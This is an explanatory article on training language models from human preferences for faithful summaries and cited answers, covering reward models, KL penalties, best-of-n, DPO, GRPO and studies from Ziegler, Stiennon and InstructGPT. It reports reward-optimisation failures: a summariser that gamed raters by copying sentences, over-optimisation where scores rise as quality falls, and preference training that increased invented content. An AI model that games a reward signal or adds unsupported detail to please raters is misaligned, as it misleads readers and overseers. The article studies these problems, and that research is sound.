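# Training language models on human preferences for faithful summaries and web-based answers

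## What is a faithful answer, and how is a model trained on preferences?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train one on human preferences, researchers show raters two or more of its outputs for the same input and ask them to pick the best. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reworked it with larger models and closer contact with the raters. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied it to answering questions after searching the web. All three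 teams worked at OpenAI. DeepMind followed in 2022 with GopherCite, which quotes its evidence word for word.

The goal of each project was to produce text that readers could rely on. This requires at least four things, and a system can achieve three of them but fail at the fourth.

### Four ways to fail

Take an invented example. A driver asks, "Can I take my 12-tonne lorry over Harwick bridge yet?", and a system has to answer from one newspaper article:

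> Harwick bridge reopened on Monday after eleven weeks of repairs. Lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the ring road until May.

The newspaper got the month wrong: the council's order runs until June. Here are four answers.

| Answer | Page it cites | Faithful to the article | True | Citation accurate | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the ring road. Engineers found a cracked girder in January. | The article, then the engineers' report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
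| No, lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the ring road until May. | The article | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No, lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the ring road for now. | A tourist page about the bridge's ironwork | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harwick bridge reopened on Monday after eleven weeks of repairs. | The article | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A text is faithful if its source supports everything in it. The answer that mentions a cracked girder is unfaithful to the article, which never mentions one, even though the engineers' report confirms the crack. A text is true, or factually accurate, if it agrees with the world. The answer that gives "until May" matches its source exactly but is false, and a rater who has only the article will mark it correct. A citation is accurate if the cited page supports the statement it is attached to, and the tourist page does not support a statement about lorries.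 Helpfulness is how well a text serves the reader's purpose, as a rater or user judges it. An answer that mentions only that the bridge reopened on Monday is unhelpful to the driver, who may well set off in a 12-tonne lorry.

Researchers disagree about whether the girder sentence is a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call any stretch of a summary that the document does not support a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material from the document. For example, one model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article had named him as a likely rival for mayor of London. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere, which may be true. One model correctly dated the election to 2016, though the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues call such true additions factual hallucinations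 and accept them where they make for a better summary. Stricter usage keeps "hallucination" for a statement presented as fact that neither the source nor reliable knowledge supports, so neither the girder sentence nor the 2016 date would count. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the distinction to names and other entities in a summary, labelling each as non-hallucinated, a factual hallucination, a non-factual hallucination or an intrinsic hallucination.

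The tolerant view is reasonable in principle, but with the models of 2020, a detail that was missing from the article was very probably false. When trained annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles for Maynez and colleagues, they found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in the article, were wrong. Much newer models have far more factual knowledge, so the 90% figure will not apply to them, but a reader who has only the article still can't tell which added details are true.

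### Support, and two ways to count it

A claim is supported when the evidence shown with it is enough to convince a reader that the whole claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues developed a framework for raters to apply this test, called "attributable to identified sources", and tried it on conversational question answering, summarisation and the description of tables (*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, 2021). Liu, Zhang and Liang summarise the test in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023): a statement is fully supported if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to these cited pages, …" with the statement in the gap.

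Because the judgment is a yes or a no, it lends itself to automation. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes two automatic versions. AutoAIS uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. AttrScore is a fine-tuned language model that gives finer labels, distinguishing a page that contradicts a statement from one that merely fails to support it. The paper argues that checking a statement against a whole document is of little use to a person, who still has to find the relevant line, so it checks each sentence of the source separately.

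Studies define "supported" differently, which matters when comparing their results. Nakano and colleagues told raters to accept a claim if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it, and did not require them to do their own research. Liu and colleagues required a source even for common knowledge such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. An answer full of uncited common knowledge would score well under the first rule but badly under the second. A claim can pass under either rule and still be false if its source is wrong.

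Two measures summarise how well a whole answer cites. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. The opening sentence carries two citations, each of which supports it completely. The next two sentences carry one good citation apiece. The last sentence cites a page on some other subject. Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations do their job, so precision is 80%. (Liu and colleagues also combine the two in a harmonic mean, which comes to about 77% here.)

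Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. Deleting the bad citation raises precision to 100%, but the last sentence is still unsupported. Citing every page on the web for every sentence would make recall very high and precision very low.

A separate rule covers pages that support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count towards precision. If one of the pages had covered both benefits, the page that covered only one would have counted against precision. Scoring whole sentences is a weakness, because a sentence with four sound claims and one invented one fails in the same way as a sentence with no sound claims.

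Neither measure includes helpfulness. Liu and colleagues asked raters about it separately, using a five-point scale of how much they agreed that the response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query".

### The texts behind the studies

The same five datasets come up again and again.

- Reddit TL;DR pairs posts with the summaries their own writers added ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues cut some 3 million posts down to 123,169, kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and ended up with a collection about two-thirds of which concerns relationships.
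- CNN/Daily Mail holds more than 300,000 news articles, each with the bullet-point highlights from the news site serving as its summary.
- ELI5 collects questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", most of which need a paragraph or more to answer.
- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, with long and short answers taken from Wikipedia.
- TruthfulQA is a set of short questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It scores truth and informativeness separately, and "I have no comment" counts as true.

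### Why imitation does not single out invented facts

The obvious way to get good summaries is to show a model good summaries. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has already learned to predict general text trains further on example outputs, and the training raises the probability it gives to each token of the example. The loss for an input x and a reference text y is

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

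where π stands for the policy, the model that writes the outputs. Every token enters the sum in the same way. Say the reference reads "lorries must use the ring road until May". If the model gave "May" a probability of 0.1 because it leaned towards "March", it pays −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gave "lorries" a probability of 0.1 because it leaned towards "trucks", it also pays 2.3. The first slip sends a lorry to the bridge while the ban still holds, and the second is a matter of dialect. Stiennon and colleagues name this as one cause of the gap between what fine-tuning optimises and what people want: the objective draws no line between making up facts and choosing a different synonym.

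The reference summaries are also a problem because they are often unfaithful themselves, so a model that imitated them perfectly would learn to add information that isn't in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, raters for Stiennon and colleagues preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. Surprised by this, the researchers checked 20 cases in which the raters' preference was strong. In 10 of them, the reference summary contained information that wasn't in the article, and in 13 it left out a key point, probably because journalists write these summaries for people who have already seen the headline.

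Scoring against a reference inherits the same problem. ROUGE, for years the standard automatic score for summaries, counts shared words. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization Systems*, gives the basic version as

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output) / (n-grams in the reference)

where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Dividing by the n-grams in the output gives a precision version, which stops a model from winning by length, and researchers usually report the harmonic mean of the two. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

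If the reference is "Lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the ring road until May", the output "Lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the ring road until March" gives the wrong month but matches ten of the eleven words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 91%. "Heavy trucks cannot cross before May" is a fair paraphrase but matches only one word, for a recall of 9%.

The same thing happens with real outputs. For the article about the London election, Maynez and colleagues print a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" has already become mayor. The candidate was Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative who had only won his party's nomination. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, only about four points below the 50.0 for a summary whose single error was calling him a "former" candidate. Across their data, entailment models tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. ROUGE also gets less informative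 as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with raters about 57% of the time on outputs of supervised models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on outputs of a preference-trained one.

### From comparisons to a reward

In most of this work, preference training still starts with supervised fine-tuning, because a model must write passable summaries before people can usefully compare them. The fine-tuned model, π_start, is the starting point for all later steps.

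Stiennon and colleagues next collected comparisons. They sampled summaries of a post from the current policy, earlier policies and the human references, paired them, and asked raters which was better. Ziegler and colleagues had shown four at a time, so that raters could judge more summaries for each long text they read. They had also tried asking for absolute scores, but found that people could not give fine-grained ones consistently.

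A rater's choice between two summaries reflects everything the rater cares about. Stiennon and colleagues defined accuracy as the degree to which a summary's statements appear in the post, and coverage as how much of the post's important information it includes. Their raters scored these separately in some evaluations, but the training data contain only the overall preference, with no record of which quality decided it. The researchers illustrated the tension between the two with a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress. The first summary described her as doubting whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says, but it also covered her worries about the bridal party. The second was entirely accurate but mentioned only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

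The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), in place of a next token. For each comparison its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model treats σ of the score gap as the probability that a rater prefers the first text. A gap of 0 means 50%. A gap of 1 means σ(1), about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. If the model scores the preferred summary 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. With four options, as in Ziegler and colleagues, the probability of the chosen text is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign that a loss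 needs.) Ties can go in too: Nakano and colleagues entered "equally good" as a 50% preference for each side.

Only differences between scores enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0. The loss contains no term for faithfulness. The reward model can learn to penalize invented facts if raters do, but if raters miss them, or mind them less than a dull summary, it learns to score summaries the same way.

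### Reinforcement learning with a leash

Training now adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples outputs, compares each one's reward with the reward a separate "value" network predicted, and makes the outputs that beat the prediction more likely, in small steps. The reward model gives one score for the complete summary, so an invented name is not scored separately from twenty well-chosen words in the same summary.

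If the score were the only goal, the policy could drift towards strange texts that happen to score well. So the full reward subtracts a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

The logarithm compares the output's probability under the current policy with its probability under the starting model. Its average over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of 1 nat means the output is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting model, and 10 nats means it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

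Suppose β is 0.05. An output that scores 2.0 and has moved 10 nats from the starting model gets a reward of 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. An output that scores 1.6 and has moved 1 nat gets a higher reward, 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.55. If β is below about 0.044, the first output gets the higher reward instead. β therefore sets how much the reward model's score counts against staying close to the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their main runs, and the resulting policies ended up 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion) from their starting models. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

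Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Over-optimisation occurs beyond that range, when the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

There is an exact answer to the question of what this training aims at. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that maximises the penalised reward as

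π_ideal(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

To see why, let Z be the constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1. The average penalised reward of any policy π equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_ideal. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_ideal has the highest possible average penalised reward.

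Under the formula, training re-weights the texts the starting model could have written, so a text with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability. Small errors in the score can have large effects. With β at 0.05, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's odds by e², about 7.4, and an extra full point multiplies them by e²⁰, nearly 500 million. If the reward model overrates confident invented detail by 0.1, a gap no rater would notice in any single comparison, the odds of such detail rise more than sevenfold under the ideal policy. Actual training stops well short of that ideal. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap after 2 million sampled texts, though longer training mostly closed it.

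### Best-of-n

The same reward model can improve outputs without further training of the policy. Best-of-n, also known as rejection sampling or reranking, draws n outputs from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It is simple and hard to get wrong, but it takes n times as much computing for every answer. Nakano and colleagues drew between 4 and 64 answers per question.

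Picking winners changes the distribution of outputs, so best-of-n has a distance from the starting model too. The usual formula is

KL ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 that is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.2 nats. For n = 512 it is 5.2 nats, since each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7. Both are well below the 14 and 18 nats of the PPO policies. Stiennon and colleagues report that at the same average reward model score, raters judged PPO and best-of-n outputs to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model.

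Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which several papers treated as an exact equality, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As the number of draws increases, the higher-scoring output is chosen almost every time and the true distance approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the n draws rarely repeat the same text. That is usually a safe assumption for summaries and paragraph-length answers sampled with some randomness, so the 3.2 is a good approximation, but the formula would be badly off for a model that answers "yes" or "no".

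### Two later shortcuts: DPO and GRPO

PPO is complicated because it uses the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value network, and has to generate new text throughout training. Much of the later work on faithfulness and citations uses one of two simpler methods.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. Beirami and colleagues count it among the methods that address the same penalised objective as the reinforcement learning above. The trick is to read the formula for the ideal policy backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

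r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given input, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Put the rest into the reward model's loss and the reward model disappears:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(preferred|x) / π_start(preferred|x) ) − β log( π(other|x) / π_start(other|x) ) )

Say β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer e² times as likely as it was and the other answer e² times less likely. The gap inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred, so the model can still learn from this pair. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and needs no sampling during training. It also works with pairs from any source, so an entailment model can pick the "preferred" answer instead of a person.

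Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, stays closer to PPO but drops the value network. For each input the policy writes a group of answers, and something scores them all, either a reward model or an automatic check. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

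Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with limited steps and a KL penalty much as before. If four answers to a question score 1, 0, 0 and 1 on a pass-or-fail check of their citations, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, so training needs questions on which the model passes only some of the time.

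## Did preference training make summaries more accurate?

The answer depends on which models are compared. These projects usually produce a base model, a supervised model fine-tuned from it on examples, and a preference-trained model. The effect of the raters' choices is the difference between the last two, because a comparison with the base model also includes the effect of the examples. The main studies that allow a comparison with the supervised model date from 2019 to 2022. They used models much weaker than current ones, so their error rates don't apply to current models.

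### The summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues skipped the supervised step for their main summarisers and trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, directly on preferences. Raters working through the company Scale AI read an article or a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. The largest runs used 60,000 of these labels. As the policy trained, the team sent its latest summaries to raters and used the labels that came back to retrain the reward model 19 times. This kept the reward model's training data up to date with the kind of text the policy was writing. A version that learned only from ratings of GPT-2's original outputs often wrote inaccurate summaries.

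Three raters voted on summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset. They chose the preference-trained model over the supervised one for 97% of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and 80% of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail), and over the human-written reference summary for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. The explanation was that their model had mostly stopped writing its own sentences. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. It lost slightly more often than it won against a baseline that copies the first three sentences.

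The models copied selectively. On TL;DR, 28% of the model's summaries opened with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but they did not attribute this skill to the reward model, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any preference training.

Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers themselves checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

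| Model | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preference-trained | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preference-trained only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The two middle rows are the fair test of preference training. The model that had supervised training first kept paraphrasing, and copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. Training it on 60,000 preference labels added three accurate summaries on TL;DR and one on CNN/Daily Mail. With samples this small, that is no evidence of a gain, because the difference on TL;DR is 10 percentage points and its standard error is about 12. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed the meaning, and preference training did not noticeably reduce these errors.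 The preference-trained model in the bottom row was accurate because it copied whole sentences, which usually stay true to the article, and so avoided the difficult part of the task.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why the raters rewarded copying. The first is that raters followed their instructions, which were to mark a summary down for including information that doesn't appear in the text and did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time before preference training, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced them. This does not explain why the same raters so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that checking whether a sentence is copied is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is right, so raters in a hurry used copying as a stand-in for accuracy.

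The agreement figures fit the second explanation. Two researchers choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two raters agreed 46% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues report the agreement between a researcher and a rater as 38% in one place and 46% in another. Either way, the raters' idea of a good summary differed noticeably from the researchers'. Collecting labels during training made this hard to fix, because a careless rater's labels might already have shaped the reward model before quality checks identified the rater.

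Raters disagreed partly because each of the four summaries might have a different fault, and they had to decide which fault was the least bad. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

### Closer work with raters

The following year, Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the raters. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, and retrained their models between batches. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed those who performed worst. Before reading the post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because someone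 who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. The rater then read the post and compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. The team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

On a subset of these comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2019, since a random choice between two summaries already gives 50% agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between researchers barely changes between the two studies, from 0.48 to 0.46. The raters, however, had come to judge summaries about as the researchers did. Their agreement with researchers rises from between 0.17 and 0.28 to 0.54, or to 0.46 using the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues estimate for the whole training set.

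The labels were still noisy. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other reached about 95% agreement, which suggests that many disagreements arose because someone had overlooked something, not because tastes differed. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison to cover more summaries. The task also got harder as the models improved. Two raters agreed on about 71% of pairs written by the larger supervised model, but on only about 60% of pairs written by its preference-trained successor (with a wide margin of error).

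The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and this time preference training started from a supervised model. The main measure was how often raters preferred a model's summary to the reference summary. The smaller preference-trained model won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%.

Length accounts for part of this. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the story. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries a rater will prefer from which models wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the preference-trained models' win rate against the references by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter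 model still won about 65% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the result outside OpenAI in 2024. They rebuilt the whole procedure with the openly available Pythia models and described it in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Quality again rose with model size, and their models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Another language model judged which summary in each pair was better overall, so the reproduction supports the win rates but doesn't show whether the summaries were more accurate.

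### What the raters were rewarding

The instructions for comparisons listed six qualities of a good summary and told raters to give more weight to those near the top. Accuracy was third, after "essence" and clarity and ahead of purpose, concision and style. A rater could follow the instructions and still choose a clear summary with a small error over a muddled one without any, so a win rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the summaries were more faithful.

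An example from Stiennon and colleagues shows how raters can prefer a summary that is no more faithful than the alternative. A 20-year-old man asks Reddit for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach and the girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. The preference-trained model's summary also includes the cycling, the fact that this is his first date, and his nerves. Both summaries are faithful to the post, so a rater who picks the second is rewarding it for telling more of the story.

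Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Every model did well on coherence, or how easily the summary reads on its own, so it had little room to improve. The preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised models on both accuracy and coverage, and stood out most on coverage. Raters gave a perfect 7 for overall quality to 45% of the larger preference-trained model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. Across all the models tested, on both Reddit posts and news, overall quality correlated closely with coverage.

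Accuracy improved, and this time copying does not explain the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues measured the overlap between summary and post by the word pairs that appear in both in the same order. The larger preference-trained model copied slightly less than the supervised model, with an overlap of 46% compared with 49%. This is better evidence than anything from 2019 that training on preferences can make a paraphrasing model more accurate.

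It is harder to say how faithful the summaries became, because only average accuracy scores are available. A reader who relies on a summary would want to know what share of them contain an unsupported statement, and an average doesn't show that. The scoring rules capped accuracy at 5 if a summary made any statement that was missing from the post or contradicted it, however minor, and lowered the score to about 4 if the statement was substantial. An average of 6 could therefore mean that nearly every summary had a trivial flaw, or that half were perfect and half contained an unsupported statement.

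The paper includes one randomly drawn comparison between two summaries by the larger preference-trained model. The post they summarize is by a veterinary assistant who has tried everything against fleas. She says only a drug called Comfortis has worked, which worries her because some dogs react badly to it. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, and the other begins with the claim that nothing has worked. Both contradict the post on its central point, so a rater choosing between them can't reward a faithful summary. One pair can't show how common such errors were, but this one came from the best model in the study and wasn't chosen for its errors.

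### What the reward model could detect

The policy learns about faithfulness only through the reward model's scores, so it matters which errors lower them. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action. The smaller reward model scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%. Errors of this kind had spoiled many of the paraphrases in 2019, so penalising them this reliably is a plausible reason for the improvement in accuracy.

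The reward models also did well on small corrections. When raters made minimal edits to improve existing summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. Individual corrections could still lower the score. In one summary, the writer shows a friend a picture of a tarantula, the friend smashes the phone, and the writer has "lost a good friend". A rater corrected "friend" to "phone", and the score fell by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that a rater would prefer the uncorrected version.

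Another test is closer to the problem of invented detail. Users of the forum r/tifu post embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries of these stories. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time, and the larger model did so about a quarter of the time. The smaller model had probably learned that good summaries tend to end this way, because posts asking for advice dominate the training data. Neither test shows how the reward models would score a plausible made-up fact, such as a wrong age or an extra argument with a sister, which a rater might also miss.

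Both reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When an edit improved a summary and lengthened it, both figures were about 89%. This bias matters for faithfulness because the simplest way to repair an unsupported clause is to delete it. The reward model scores such deletions too low, so training on its scores can teach a policy to keep the clause.

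### News articles and ROUGE

A model that had only learned patterns specific to Reddit would do badly on other texts, so Stiennon and colleagues had their models summarize CNN/Daily Mail news articles without further training. They asked raters to score the summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality.

| Summaries of news articles | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
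| Preference-trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Preference training on Reddit posts brought a model's news summaries nearly level with those of a same-sized model trained on news summaries, even though the Reddit model's were little more than half as long. What it learned from raters about summarising posts evidently carried over to articles. The reward model carried over too, agreeing with raters on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). Coming close to the human references is less impressive than it sounds, because these are the news-site highlights that often contain facts missing from the article. Copying the article's opening scored higher than everything else in the table, as it had in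 2019, although much of its lead came from its length. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that it would have scored 5.68 at the length of the references.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also tested whether ROUGE, an automatic word-overlap score, could replace the reward models trained on human preferences. In this best-of-n test, the smaller supervised model generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and the best was selected using either ROUGE or a reward model. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries a little, but quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models, then declined. Optimizing too strongly for a reward model's score can also make summaries worse, but only after much more improvement. The preference-trained policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones, so anyone relying on ROUGE would have concluded that preference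 training had made the summaries slightly worse.

### InstructGPT and the missing middle figure

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method beyond summaries in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 on requests from OpenAI's customers and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine outputs for each request to provide comparisons for the reward model.

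Some requests, such as summarising a document or answering a question from a given text, required the response to stay within a source. For these, raters marked whether the output made up information that the source did not contain. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 did so 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The comparison leaves out the supervised model that came between them, so it does not show how much of this large improvement came from training on human preferences.

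OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022, includes a table that fills the gap.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up information on tasks with a source | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The whole reduction in invented content came from imitating the contractors' examples. Preference training then more than doubled the rate of invented content, from 7.8% to 17.2%. (The announcement's figure for InstructGPT is a little below the paper's 21%. OpenAI notes that the models it deployed were updated versions trained by a slightly different method, which may be the reason.) Raters still preferred the largest preference-trained model, InstructGPT, to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time across customers' requests of all kinds.

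On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and come with no source text, the supervised model did no better than GPT-3, but preference training doubled its score. The same training step therefore made the model more truthful about the world by one measure while making it less faithful to a given text by another. Measuring only one of the two, or combining them under "hallucination", would have hidden this difference.

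There are at least two likely reasons for the rise in invented content. First, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because those were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from judgments made by a different standard from the one the researchers used to grade the result. Second, most of the requests behind the reward model were for tasks where making things up was harmless or even the point. Brainstorming and open-ended writing together made up 57% of the requests, and a story about a frog, for example, should contain details that the request does not. Summarisation made up only 4.2% and answering from a given text 2.6%, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn that summaries should not contain invented details.

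Differences in length may also explain some of the gap. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model looked good partly because its outputs were very short or broken. Short answers leave less room for invented details, so if the supervised model was also terse when it had a source to work from, the 7.8% figure makes it look more accurate than it is.

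This seems to contradict the summarisation study, in which preference training improved accuracy, but the two studies started from very different supervised models. The supervised model of Stiennon and colleagues had imitated summaries that Reddit users wrote hastily under their own posts. These were often poor, so careful raters had a lot to correct. The supervised InstructGPT had imitated responses that contractors were paid to write, and it rarely made things up even before preference training. To find out how much of the improvement on Reddit needed comparisons, one would have to pay the raters to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, then fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues considered this baseline but left it out because it would have cost too much.

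## How can people judge text they have no time to check?

A rater can check a summary of a Reddit post by reading the post, but reading a book takes much longer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) report that their raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read one book, and another hour to summarise it. Even a single sentence can be slow to check if it requires research. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to look things up online and judge whether sentences from a Google chatbot's answers were accurate. Participants checked about 25 sentences an hour and misjudged a quarter of them.

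The reward model learns from such mistakes too. Researchers have tried to address this by splitting the task into pieces small enough to check and by giving the rater a model to help.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, took the first route with novels of more than 100,000 words on average. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
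2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. Its input also includes summaries of earlier passages, which tell it who the characters are and what has happened so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book.
4. The program and the model repeat the joining and summarising until one summary remains, usually after four rounds in all.

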